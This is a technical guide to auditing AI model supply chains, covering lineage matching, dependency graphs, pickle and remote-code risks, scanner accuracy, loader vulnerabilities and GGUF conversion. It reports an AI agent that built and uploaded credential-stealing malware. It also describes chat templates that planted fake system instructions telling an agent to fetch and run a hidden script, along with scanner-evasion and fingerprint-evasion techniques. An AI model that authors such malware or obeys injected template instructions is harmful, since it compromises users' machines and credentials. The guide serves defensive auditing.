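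The result also depends on which candidate ancestors the auditor supplies. AlphaMonarch-7B descends from Monarch-7B, and when the candidates included Monarch-7B, the fit gave Monarch-7B a share of 1.000. When they included only earlier ancestors, the fit divided the shares among those, with 0.44 going to one grandparent. An auditor who read those shares as a merge recipe would record a merge that never happened.

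### How far to trust a match

To test the search for parents, Bin Adil and Aamir used 15 models whose origins the developers had documented, and eight candidate parents. They scored 13 models and set aside two that the program wasn't designed to handle. The true parent ranked first for all 13. The lowest score for a true parent was 0.94 and the highest among 107 unrelated pairs was 0.66, so the 0.90 threshold separated the two groups completely. The AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one, was 1.0. Bin Adil and Aamir also report that no score fell in the abstention range, but 0.66 is inside it.

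These are good results on a small test. A program that wrongly matched 1% of unrelated pairs would still have about a one-in-three chance of making no mistakes on 107 of them. If its errors were independent, comparing a model with 37 unrelated bases would produce at least one false match about 31% of the time, so an auditor should treat a surprising match as a reason to look for other evidence.

A failure to match is even weaker evidence. One of the two models set aside was SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. The parent was among the candidates, but the program can't yet align models of different depths, so it returned "no match" and reported the different number of layers.

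Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can leave out the tag and also reorder the units inside the network. Reordering moves the weights to different positions without changing what the network computes, which defeats the direct comparisons. It doesn't change the singular values, so a model that matches another on those alone looks suspicious. Bin Adil and Aamir don't claim to catch an adversary who is willing to retrain the model extensively. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) bypassed ten recent schemes for identifying a model's owner while keeping the models useful. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) describes a newer method that held up against an attacker who knew how it worked but not which private inputs the owner would test.

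Comparing weights does not reveal distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's outputs, because the two share no weights. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) perfectly separated true descendants from distilled models on small benchmarks. This correctly shows that the distilled models did not inherit the teacher's weights, but it gives an auditor no way to find the teacher. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), who mapped the declared links among 908,449 models in *AI Supply Chain Galaxy*, call detecting such hidden dependencies an open research question.

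An auditor can't infer shared weights from similar behaviour, because models trained separately on the same text can also behave alike. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares the words that models' internal states favour on 250 fixed questions. Models trained separately on identical data had a similarity of 0.48, while fine-tunes of a shared base had only 0.39.

### Dependencies that leave no trace in the weights

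The model card for SmolLM3, a small language model from Hugging Face, lists a collection of mathematical web pages called FineMath among its training data. A classifier trained on ratings from Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct selected those pages. Llama's ratings therefore influenced SmolLM3's training data, but SmolLM3's card doesn't mention Llama, and no comparison of weights would reveal the connection.

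Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, traced this chain with ModSleuth, an AI agent system that reads public documents and follows each dependency upstream. They call a dependency direct if it affects the model's training or weights. Direct dependencies include a parent model, a dataset and any model that wrote or filtered training text, along with the direct dependencies of each. An indirect dependency, such as a benchmark used to choose between versions, influences the developers' decisions without entering training. Models that a paper only cites or uses for comparison don't count.

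ModSleuth works in stages:

1. It gathers the developer's papers, model and dataset cards, blog posts and code.
2. It lists every model and dataset they mention and works out which item each name refers to.
3. It builds the links, attaching the passage that supports each one, and flags conflicts between documents.
4. It repeats the process for each upstream item.

Stage 2 is difficult because model names are often vague. "Olmo 3 32B" could mean any of several models. ModSleuth stores names in what Adhikesaven and colleagues call an identity lattice, with the family at the top, partly specified versions below it and exact repositories at the bottom. If a paper gives only the family and size, ModSleuth links to the entry at that level. An auditor can do the same by hand, writing "some version of Olmo 3 32B" instead of guessing which one.

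They tested ModSleuth on four well-documented releases and compared it with general-purpose AI systems that had the same targets and similar instructions. It found 1,060 verified dependencies, and the best of the other systems found 314. Most of the advantage came from two releases:

| Release | ModSleuth | Best other system |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super (NVIDIA) | 613 | 156 |
| Olmo 3 | 305 | 91 |
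| SmolLM3 | 98 | 77 |
| DR Tulu, a research assistant | 44 | 46 |

Following every path through the combined graph raises the total to 1,654 links. Only 28 of them (1.7%) connect a model to one that supplied its weights. Another 350 represent operations on training data, such as generating or filtering it, and 463 are indirect. Even a perfect weight comparison would therefore have missed more than 98% of the links disclosed in the documents.

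Those documents are scattered. Of the 9,112 links in the full graph, 23.5% have evidence only in training code and 7.3% only on Hugging Face cards. The DR Tulu paper says that OpenAI models generated its training data. Its appendix also mentions data from a tool called ScholarQA, whose code uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet by default, so finding the dependency on Claude took both the appendix and the tool's code.

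Two versions of Olmo 3 have the longest chains, at eight steps, while DR Tulu's have two. As with Hong and colleagues' maps, these sizes partly reflect how much each developer publishes. They also depend on the method. ModSleuth found 409 upstream items for Olmo 3 Instruct, while Hong and colleagues mapped 681 by hand for OLMo 3.

ModSleuth's evaluation has no complete list of dependencies to compare its results against. Adhikesaven and colleagues tried to make one by hand, but after many hours on a single model they still couldn't complete it. Instead, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check the evidence for each link and counted only the links it confirmed. They acknowledge that the two systems could misread evidence in the same way, because ModSleuth runs on Claude Code. The count also doesn't measure what fraction of the real dependencies ModSleuth found. An auditor can use such a graph as a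 list of leads, with a passage to read for each one.

Some of the leads affect how much to trust a developer's test scores. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super on data derived from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and then reported the model's score on that benchmark. An auditor who finds a link like this should test the model on other tasks.

### From evidence to a record

The quickest checks come first:

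1. Read the declared parent at the exact commit in use, then the parent's own tag, and continue until the tags run out. For an adapter, also read its configuration, which names the model it needs.
2. Where the weights are available, compare them with the declared parent and then with other base models of the same shape. For a converted copy, the comparison has to allow for rounding.
3. Search the developer's papers, cards, dataset pages and training scripts for models that wrote, filtered or graded the training data. Save the passage for each, then repeat the search for the upstream models that matter most.
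4. Record each link with its evidence, and record each search that found nothing.

The auditor should find out why the tag and the weights don't match before recording a mismatch. The uploader may have named a sibling of the real parent, or somebody may have changed the number of layers. A missing tag is not a mismatch, so if an untagged model's weights strongly match another model's, the auditor should record that model as the parent, note that this was inferred from the weights, and ask the uploader to confirm it.

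For `helpdesk`, the record might look like this:

| Question | Evidence | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Which model did Quinn convert? | The tag names `uni/search`, and the weights match | `uni/search`: declared, supported by weights |
| Does `lab/base` have a parent? | No tag, and no match with 37 base models | None found; list of the 37 attached |
| Which models helped to train `lab/base`? | The lab's report names `lab/teacher` | `lab/teacher`: documented; others unknown |
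| What did `lab/teacher` learn from? | No public documents | Unknown; the auditor has asked the lab |

The entry for the second question is narrower than "no parent" because the parent could be a model outside the 37. Another auditor with a longer list can continue the search. Step 2 is impossible for a model available only through an API, and the entry should give that as the reason.

Unknown parents also make any count of a model's descendants uncertain. Suppose ten models on the hub declare `lab/base` as their parent, and five others have the same shape but declare no parent. Until somebody compares the weights of those five, an auditor knows only that `lab/base` has between 10 and 15 descendants in this group. An auditor who reports ten is assuming that the other five are unrelated to `lab/base`.

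## Finding the code that runs when a model is loaded

The history of a model's weights doesn't show whether the model is safe to load. Loading a model runs a lot of code, and an attacker can supply or change some of it in four ways:

- A pickle file can contain instructions that run while the loader opens it.
- The model's configuration can name remote code, which the loader downloads and runs.
- A crafted file can exploit a flaw in the loader, even if the file holds only data and the operator has refused remote code.
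- The loader depends on other packages, and a malicious release of any of them can run whenever the loader does.

An attacker who controls only a model repository can use pickle files, remote code or loader flaws. Attacking through a dependency requires an account that can publish a package, and npm's measures apply to that case unchanged.

### Files that run code when they open

Most instructions in a pickle file build ordinary objects such as lists and arrays. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risky ones into three kinds: those that import a function or other object from an installed package, those that call it, and those that alter an existing object. A typical attack imports a function that runs system commands, then calls it.

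Harmless models need these instructions too. Many YOLO models, which detect objects in images, import Python's general-purpose `getattr` function to rebuild part of the network, and an attacker can misuse the same function. A file's imports alone therefore can't show whether the file is malicious.

Safer formats haven't replaced pickle. Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, all with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%). The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular of these models had 7.2 million downloads a month. File extensions don't reliably show which files need pickle. Of 1,266 files that had a suspicious extension but no scan result from Hugging Face, 685 needed pickle and 580 didn't.

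Some loaders accept only approved functions, as PyTorch does with `weights_only=True`. These loaders can also reject harmless models. PickleBall, a research loader of this type, rejected 51 of 252 harmless models in its own evaluation, 36 of them YOLO models. A developer whose model won't load can turn the restriction off, so an auditor should search the code for `weights_only=False`.

Pickle isn't the only format to worry about. Digregorio and colleagues went through the official ways of saving a model in five widely used machine-learning frameworks, and each framework had at least one that can run arbitrary code by design:

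| Framework | Can run code by design | Safer option |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Pickle with `weights_only=False` | Pickle with `weights_only=True` |
| TensorFlow | SavedModel | Training checkpoints |
| Keras | Old HDF5 model files, or `.keras` files with `safe_mode=False` | `.keras` files with `safe_mode=True`, or weights alone |
| scikit-learn | Pickle, joblib, cloudpickle | ONNX, Skops |
| XGBoost | Pickle | JSON or UBJSON |

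SavedModel stores a model as a graph of TensorFlow operations and contains no pickle data, but the format's developers warn against loading a model from an untrusted source.

Most of the safer options are safer because they store less. A checkpoint, like a safetensors file, leaves out the definition of the network, so the risk returns if the operator gets the definition from a stranger's repository. ONNX limits a model to a set of standard operations, which can't express many scikit-learn models. Keras's safe mode and Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models, are meant to rebuild a complete model safely, but Digregorio and colleagues bypassed both.

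### How often scanners are wrong

A scanner examines a pickle file without running it, usually by comparing the names of the functions the file imports with a list. Fickling has a list of safe names and flags everything else, ModelScan has a list of dangerous names, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, has both kinds of list.

Qin and colleagues ran all three on 715 files. They had inspected 706 of these by hand and found nothing malicious. The other nine were test attacks that researchers had built to get past scanners.

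| | PickleScan | ModelScan | Fickling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 685 harmless files: share that got a verdict | 98.4% | 69.5% | 99.6% |
| Share of those verdicts that were false alarms | 22.8% | 0% | 99.4% |
| 21 harmless files that Hugging Face marks "unsafe" | Flagged all | Flagged all | Flagged all |
| Seven attacks in unusual packaging | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| Two attacks that hide a function's name | Flagged both | Missed both | No verdict |

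The seven packaged attacks work because a framework may open archive types that a scanner can't, so the scanner never reads the instructions that the framework will run. An auditor should treat a file without a scan result as unchecked. The other two attacks refer to a dangerous function through a lookup table that the file has altered, so the function's name never appears. PickleScan flagged them only because it didn't recognize the code that manages the table.

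ModelScan missed both of the attacks it scanned, but the summary row in *DITTO* lists its miss rate as 0.4%. That rate seems to come from dividing the two missed attacks by all 499 files ModelScan scanned, including harmless ones.

Real attackers have got past scanners with less effort. According to *nullifAI*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of supply-chain attacks, the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models with broken pickle files on Hugging Face in February 2025. Python follows a pickle file's instructions in order, so an attack near the start runs before Python reaches the broken part. PickleScan can now find threats in broken files.

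Qin and colleagues' own scanner, also called DITTO, examines what a file does with the functions it imports. It uses the framework to locate the pickle data, then simulates the instructions without carrying out the risky ones. It discards routine steps and uses a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to judge whether the rest are a normal part of rebuilding a model. For one malicious model, this cut 258 steps to two: the import of `eval`, a function that runs text as code, and its use on the attacker's text.

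On a benchmark of 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, DITTO classified every file and detected every attack in all three runs. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless models on average. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.966, compared with 0.776 for the best older scanner.

These results may overstate how well DITTO detects attacks. The benchmark includes the attacks that Qin and colleagues had in mind when they designed it. A scanner that missed 3% of attacks would also still have about a 6% chance of catching all 92. In addition, the language model reads text that the attacker wrote, which gives the attacker a chance to mislead it.

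Malicious models are also much rarer on a hub than in the benchmark. Suppose 10 of 10,000 pickle files are malicious. DITTO would flag those 10 and about 70 harmless files, so seven of every eight alarms would be false. PickleScan, which flagged about a quarter of the harmless files in the table, would raise about 2,500 false alarms. Checking every alarm by hand is feasible for an auditor with five models but not for a hub with millions.

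Hugging Face's labels need the same caution. It had scan results for 8,859 pickle files in the popular repositories and marked 2,998 of them "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The 21 "unsafe" files are the harmless ones in the table. Digregorio and colleagues cite a much larger count from Protect AI, whose scanner Hugging Face also uses. By April 2025, Protect AI had reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. That total includes anything its scanner flagged as suspicious, so it is not a count of attacks. Researchers who monitored the hub for three months found 91 malicious models.

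Of the five hubs Digregorio and colleagues examined, only Hugging Face had documented scanning. The others were Kaggle Models, TensorFlow Hub, Keras Hub and PyTorch Hub, and loading a model through PyTorch Hub runs Python code straight from a GitHub repository. Digregorio and colleagues also showed that Hugging Face's scanners could fail to detect shared models that exploit new flaws in Keras and Skops.

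### Remote code

In `transformers`, the `auto_map` entry in `config.json` names a model's remote code. With `trust_remote_code=True`, the loader downloads and imports the file, and importing a Python file runs it.

In November 2026 the security company JFrog found a model, llama-3.2-1b-tuned, that existed only to exploit this. Its `auto_map` pointed to files that stole passwords and access tokens from the machine, and these files ran before the loader read any weights. JFrog reported the case in *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes it in detail.

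JFrog concluded that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built and uploaded the model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine. The malicious code ran as designed and posted the agent's API key and database password to Hugging Face. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

The same code was also in two pickle files, and the chat template contained a separate attempt to run commands. PyTorch 2.6 and later block such pickle files by default, and `transformers` runs chat templates in a sandbox, though some inference servers don't. Neither protection helps a user who has agreed to remote code. (Chat templates and data appended to GGUF files can carry attacks too, as ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes.)

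Five hours later the same account published a second model with no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning, since a pickle scanner had nothing to scan. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The case is still a useful test for an audit procedure, because a procedure that checks only weight files would have passed the second model.

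A firewall might not have helped either, because the code sent the stolen data to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, which a model server normally has to reach. ThreatRoundup recommends letting such servers download from Hugging Face but not write to it.

An auditor can trace remote code as follows:

1. Search the application and the start-up options of any model server for `trust_remote_code`.
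2. At the exact commit in use, look for `auto_map` in `config.json` and the tokenizer's configuration.
3. Read the Python files it names and any others that they import.
4. If the files belong to a different repository, add that repository to the graph with its own *runs* arrow and its own pinned commit.

Pinning matters because `trust_remote_code=True` approves whatever the files contain at the next download, even if they have changed since somebody read them. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) shows that even a single load can mix versions. In some cases, `transformers` reads the configuration from one commit, then fetches the Python file from a newer one if the owner has changed the repository in between. It prints a warning but still runs the file. Hugging Face has acknowledged the flaw, but Zaban and Shani name no version that fixes it, so pinning is the practical defence.

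Some malicious code runs without a model-loading library. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and had over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. Victims had to run `loader.py` or `start.bat` themselves. The auditor should therefore ask how staff set up each model, since no setting in `transformers` can block a script that someone runs by hand.

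Datasets can also carry code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July intrusion in which a malicious dataset ran code on the company's servers through a remote-code loader and a template in the dataset's configuration. The intruder then stole credentials and moved into several internal clusters. Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to public models. A system that only runs a finished model may never load a dataset, but one that fine-tunes or tests models does, often on a machine with valuable credentials.

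### Flaws in the loader

Refusing pickle files and remote code is enough only if the loader enforces the refusal. In 2025 and 2026 researchers found several popular libraries that didn't:

| Library | What went wrong | Fixed by version |
|---|---|---|
| Keras | A configuration file could name a function outside Keras, and Keras would run it (CVE-2025-1550) | 3.9 |
| Keras | A model could use Keras's own functions to download files or turn off safe mode (CVE-2025-8747, CVE-2025-9906) | 3.11.3 |
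| Keras | Safe mode had no effect on old HDF5 files (CVE-2025-9905) | 3.11.3 |
| Skops | The name that Skops checked could differ from the function it ran (CVE-2025-54412, CVE-2025-54413) | 0.12.0 |
| `transformers` | A configuration file could make the library download and run code (CVE-2026-4372) | 5.3.0 |
| `diffusers` | The check for remote code could miss code that the library then ran (CVE-2026-44513, CVE-2026-44827, CVE-2026-45804) | 0.38.0 |

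Digregorio and colleagues found the Keras and Skops flaws by reading the source code, and a JFrog researcher independently reported the file download. The team also found a third flaw in Skops, whose tool for writing model cards could fall back on joblib, a pickle-based format, without warning. An auditor shouldn't assume that Skops 0.12.0 fixes this third flaw.

In many of these bugs, the library checks one thing and acts on another. Keras and Skops both store a model's structure as JSON, which is only data, but their loaders turn names in that data into function calls. Such a format is safe only if the loader limits which names it accepts.

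Google's security team declined to fix the problem described in the HDF5 report and told Digregorio and colleagues that it no longer treats safe mode as a security boundary. The Keras developers fixed the problem anyway. An auditor can count `safe_mode=True` as a useful precaution, but shouldn't rely on it alone to conclude that an unknown model is safe to load.

The `transformers` flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* explains that the library copied every field of `config.json` into its internal settings. One of those settings could name a repository of fast routines for graphics processors, which the library would download and run without the user's approval. It did this even with `trust_remote_code=False`, but only if the optional `kernels` package was installed. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372*, an entry in a public vulnerability database,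 advises upgrading to 5.3.0 or later.

Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of affected versions between the release that introduced the flaw and the one that fixed it. The `kernels` package had only about 1.7 million downloads in that time, less than 1% as many, so the larger number is a poor measure of how many machines were at risk. Pluto Security replies that the machines with `kernels` tend to be production servers with graphics processors, which hold the most valuable credentials. That is a good reason to check those servers first, but it doesn't make the larger number a better measure of exposure.

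The fixed version came out on 4 March 2026, but Pluto Security didn't disclose the flaw until 4 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026). Nearly three months after the fix, affected versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads. An auditor who compared installed versions with published vulnerabilities before the disclosure would have missed the flaw. Keeping loaders up to date protects against flaws that have been fixed but not yet announced, but it means accepting new releases sooner.

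The flaws in `diffusers`, a Hugging Face library for models that generate images, video and sound, arose because the library checked for remote code in the wrong place. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-44513*, the check was in the function that downloads a model, not at the point where the library loads code. Any load that bypassed the download function also bypassed the check, including loads from a local folder, which is a problem for operators who keep local copies as a precaution. Debian's *CVE-2026-44827* describes another case, in which the library ran a file during an ordinary load solely because of its name.

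CVE-2026-45804 arose because the library fetched and checked the configuration before requesting the rest of the repository, which the owner could change between the two requests. Zaban and Shani measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds, which exists only on a first or forced download, so an attacker would reach a small share of a popular model's users. Pinning a commit closes the gap because both requests then return the same version. If the pinned commit already contains a malicious file, the operator has to upgrade. Zaban and Shani date version 0.38.0 to 30 April 2026, while Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, gives 1 May.

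### Package reach behind the loader

A loader is an ordinary package, and Python's installer, pip, handles its dependencies much as npm would, so package reach means the same here as in npm. Listing the packages is simpler than in npm because a Python environment normally holds only one version of each, so a list of names doesn't leave out extra copies.

The graph by Hu and colleagues shows how uneven reach is among packages for language models. They searched PyPI and npm by keyword, then used a language model and manual review to cut 54,393 results to 13,486. In a check of 270 packages, 94.8% of the classifications were right. The five packages with the most connections have an average of 1,207 dependents, while 3,356 packages, a quarter of the total, have no links to any other package in the graph.

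Hu and colleagues also grouped packages into dependency trees. Each tree starts from a package that has no dependencies in the graph and includes every package that depends on it, so the tree's size is the starting package's reach plus one. The 2,571 trees have a median size of 2 packages and an average of 91. The largest contains 5,205 packages, or 39% of the graph.

To see how flaws might spread, the researchers matched the packages with 180 known vulnerabilities. Critical vulnerabilities affect an average of 142.1 packages at the second layer of a dependency tree and 237.8 at the third, where the number peaks. A flaw in `transformers` could affect more than 1,300 packages in all.

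These counts describe possible spread, because a package can depend on `transformers` without ever calling the flawed function. The list of vulnerabilities also reflects where people look, since 148 of the 180 came from huntr, a site that pays for reports of flaws in AI software.

This graph helps an auditor judge how attractive a loader is to an attacker. It can't provide a full list of the packages the loader depends on, because Hu and colleagues left out general-purpose packages, and a loader needs many of those to download files, read settings and fill in templates. The auditor can get that list from the operator's own machine.

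### Listing the packages and sole maintainers behind one loader

The calculation is the one for implicitly trusted packages in npm, applied to an installed Python environment. This script reads the declared dependencies of every installed package, then follows them from `transformers` until it finds nothing new:

```python
from importlib.metadata import distributions
from packaging.requirements import Requirement
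from packaging.utils import canonicalize_name

needs = {}
for package in distributions():
    name = canonicalize_name(package.metadata["Name"])
    needs[name] = {canonicalize_name(Requirement(line).name)
                   for line in package.requires or []}

trusted, queue = {"transformers"}, ["transformers"]
while queue:
    for name in needs[queue.pop()]:
        if name in needs and name not in trusted:
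            trusted.add(name)
            queue.append(name)

print(sorted(trusted))
```

The script includes the loader, because whoever can publish the loader can change what runs. It follows optional dependencies whenever they are installed, which is how an auditor would notice `kernels`. Following them can also add a testing tool that somebody installed for another reason, so the result may be slightly too long.

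The remaining steps use the registry:

1. Look up each package on PyPI and record the accounts listed as its maintainers. The author's name in the package's own metadata is free text and doesn't show who can publish.
2. Check the source repository for an automated workflow that publishes releases, and record who can edit it.
3. Count the distinct accounts across all the packages.
4. Mark each package that has only one account, and group those packages by account.
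5. Compare each installed version with a vulnerability database such as OSV.

Suppose an invented loader called `open-model` gives this result:

| Package | Needed by | Accounts that can publish it |
|---|---|---|
| `open-model` | | Fay, Gus |
| `fetch` | `open-model` | Fay, Gus |
| `tensor-file` | `open-model` | Hana |
| `template` | `open-model` | Ivo, Jo |
| `progress` | `fetch` | Hana |
| `read-settings` | `fetch` | Kit |
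| `escape` | `template` | Ivo, Jo |

The seven packages have six maintainer accounts between them, and a thief who took over any of these accounts could publish code that runs with the loader. Two people are the sole maintainers of three packages, since Hana alone publishes both `tensor-file` and `progress`. If she stopped working on them, neither would have a publisher. An auditor who checked only the direct dependencies would find one package with a sole maintainer and would miss Kit's account.

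A company may publish through one account shared by dozens of employees or build servers, so a package that appears to have a sole maintainer may be safe from abandonment but unusually exposed to account theft. PyPI shows only the account, so the auditor has to ask the company who can use it.

The list doesn't include some of the code that the loader depends on. Python packages often contain compiled libraries from other projects, and the graphics driver comes from the chip maker. If the model has remote code, its Python files may import packages that `transformers` doesn't need, and the auditor should run the script again starting from each of those packages.

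## Checking converted and quantized copies

`helpdesk` runs Quinn's GGUF copy of the university's search model. Even if the loader is sound and the parent is known, that copy may behave differently from the original. An auditor has to work out which changes the conversion required and whether Quinn, or anyone else, made others.

### Who makes the copies

People convert models mainly to run them on their own machines. Programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama run GGUF files, while many authors publish only safetensors. People also quantize models to make them smaller. A model with 7 billion weights takes about 15 GB at 16 bits per weight, but the quantized copy of Mistral-7B that Bin Adil and Aamir tested is 4.4 GB.

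Some model authors run the conversion script and publish the result themselves, but often a volunteer does it. Hugging Face's spring review (2026) reports that unaffiliated developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and that individuals and small groups concentrated on quantizing, adapting and redistributing other people's models. AI World names Bartowski and the MLX community among the most downloaded of these publishers. The 39% also includes original models and fine-tunes, so unaffiliated developers' converted copies must account for a smaller share of downloads.

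No one seems to have published a count of how few accounts make most quantized copies, comparable to the 20 accounts that reached half of npm. The calculation would need download counts and a way to identify quantized models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) released Hugging Face's weekly download history from June 2020 to August 2025. Hugging Face has no single flag for quantized models, so *Learning From the Best* (2026) searches names and tags for terms such as "gguf", "gptq" and "4bit". This method misses copies whose names and tags don't include such terms.

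Popular copies also keep changing. Palo Alto Networks lists part of one Gemma 4 repository's history, in which a single person repeatedly adds, renames and removes GGUF files.

### Hugging Face's conversion service

Hugging Face runs a service that converts pickle files to safetensors. A user enters the name of any repository, even one they don't own, and the service downloads the weights, converts them and offers the new file to the owner as a pull request from an account called SFconvertbot.

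In February 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed that a malicious model could take over Hugging Face's conversion service. The converter opened pickle files without restrictions, so code in a submitted model ran on the machine that held the bot's access token. The converter rejected new files more than 1% larger than the old ones, but the malicious code ran before that check and could replace it. An attacker with the token could have offered altered weights to any repository under the bot's name, which owners trusted.

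HiddenLayer stopped before taking the token and gave no example of a model that someone had tampered with. The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then, each of which an owner might have had to check. A safe output format doesn't protect the conversion program, which still has to read the unsafe format. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) had already listed the PyTorch conversion utility as vulnerable to arbitrary code execution.

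An older version of Hugging Face's conversion script loads pickle files without restriction, while the later version sets `weights_only=True`. It also reloads the converted file and checks that every array matches the original. This check catches mistakes, but code that had taken over the converter could remove it.

Other converters have had similar flaws. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a function in `transformers` that ran code from a malicious model when someone converted it. An organization should therefore convert unfamiliar models on a machine that holds no credentials.

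The service can also supply weights that the model's owner never accepted. According to transformers' *Make using safetensors files automated*, if a developer requests safetensors and the repository has none, the library searches for an open pull request that contains them. If there is none, the library has the service create one, then loads the result. An auditor should check whether the cached commit belongs to the main branch or to a pull request.

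### From safetensors to GGUF

Converting to GGUF involves more changes. For a model of the Llama family, llama.cpp's tools do roughly the following:

1. They copy settings from `config.json`, such as the type of network and the number of layers, into a metadata table at the start of the new file.
2. They rename the arrays of weights. `model.layers.0.self_attn.q_proj.weight` becomes `blk.0.attn_q.weight`.
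3. They reorder the rows of two arrays in each layer, the query and key arrays, which the model uses to decide how much attention each word pays to the others.
4. They add the tokenizer's vocabulary, and store the chat template under the key `tokenizer.chat_template`.
5. They write the weights, with padding so that each array starts at a multiple of 32 bytes, the default.
6. If the user wants a smaller file, they round the weights to lower precision.

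Step 3 is needed because the model records word order by rotating pairs of numbers, and the two formats pair them differently. Hugging Face's layout pairs a row in the first half of a group with one in the second half, while llama.cpp pairs neighbouring rows. For a group of six rows, the converter changes the order from 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 0, 3, 1, 4, 2, 5.

A converter that skips this step produces a model that loads normally but generates nonsense. llama.cpp's *convert : apply Q/K RoPE permutation in NVFP4 repack path* fixed code that skipped it for one number format. The fix lowered a small Llama-type model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 4,419 to 43.9. That is nearly the same as the 44.0 of a version whose quantized weights had been expanded back to 16 bits.

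Step 6 works on small blocks of weights. In the simplest schemes, each block has a scale $s$, and the file stores a whole number $q_i$ in place of each weight $w_i$:

$$q_i = \operatorname{round}(w_i / s), \qquad w_i \approx s\,q_i.$$

Suppose a block contains 0.21, −0.10, 0.39 and −0.70, and its scale is 0.1. The file stores 2, −1, 4 and −7, and the loader recovers 0.2, −0.1, 0.4 and −0.7. A copy's name usually shows how coarse the rounding is. Q4_K_M, for instance, uses about four bits for most weights.

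The GGUF specification has optional metadata fields for the source model and for who quantized it. The file's creator fills these in, so an auditor should treat them as claims to test, like the hub's `base_model` tag. The specification also warns that llama.cpp's tokenizer may be less accurate than the original, so even a copy whose weights were converted perfectly could split some text differently.

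A file hash can't check any of these changes. A legitimate conversion alters the names, order, metadata and usually the precision, so the copy's hash won't match the original's. Two legitimate copies can also have different hashes if their makers used different converter versions. A matching hash shows only that a file is the same one somebody recorded earlier, or that two accounts hold identical files.

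### What Malspark's scan found

Someone can alter a copy without changing its weights. llama.cpp's *convert : support models with multiple chat templates* includes a script that copies a GGUF file and changes its metadata, including the chat template. Publishers need such a tool to fix faulty templates, but an attacker can use the same method.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026 for Malspark, a security project. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of them were GGUF repositories. Five of these were malicious, and together they had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day. The "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title is an overstatement, since one person can download a file several times, and downloading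 or loading one of these files wasn't enough to infect a machine.

An account named Mir2k published two of the five. ThreatRoundup gives the sequence. On 22 November the account created 14 repositories, 12 of them empty and named after models that people expected to appear soon. It then uploaded two "uncensored" models with clean chat templates and a Windows trojan after the end of the weights, where loaders don't read. On 26 November it replaced both templates with ones that added a hidden message, which made the model begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. Running that line would extract the trojan from the model file and start it.

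An auditor who read the template on 24 November would have found nothing wrong with it. If the system followed the main branch, it would have picked up the malicious template two days later. Pinning the commit would have prevented that, though the pinned file would still have contained the trojan.

The other three models came from an account named timdedid. If the user's message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction for an AI agent to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack didn't depend on a mistake by the user, but it worked only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün couldn't retrieve the script, so what it did is unknown.

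Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), but a copy with 173 downloads was still available on Ollama's hub that day. KIberblick identified the copy without downloading it, by matching its published hash to that of a file in Düzgün's analysis. An auditor can also search an organization's disks for the malicious files by hash, even if somebody has renamed them.

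Five repositories out of 226,310 is about one in 45,000. The true rate could be higher, since a scan finds only the patterns it looks for. ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the live files. KIberblick adds that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, which would exclude the 4.4 GB Mistral copy.

### Comparing a copy with its original

The most thorough check is to make the copy again. The auditor downloads the original at a known commit, converts it with the same llama.cpp version and settings, and compares the two files array by array. If the weights and metadata match, the auditor no longer has to trust whoever made the copy. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because some publishers use sample text to decide which weights to round most carefully, and the auditor can't reproduce their rounding exactly without that text.

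In that case, it is simplest to use the new copy and discard the stranger's. The new copy still needs testing, because converters have bugs. According to Debian's copy of the llama.cpp instructions, developers should verify a converted model against the original before quantizing it, and in some cases should also check the quantized model's perplexity.

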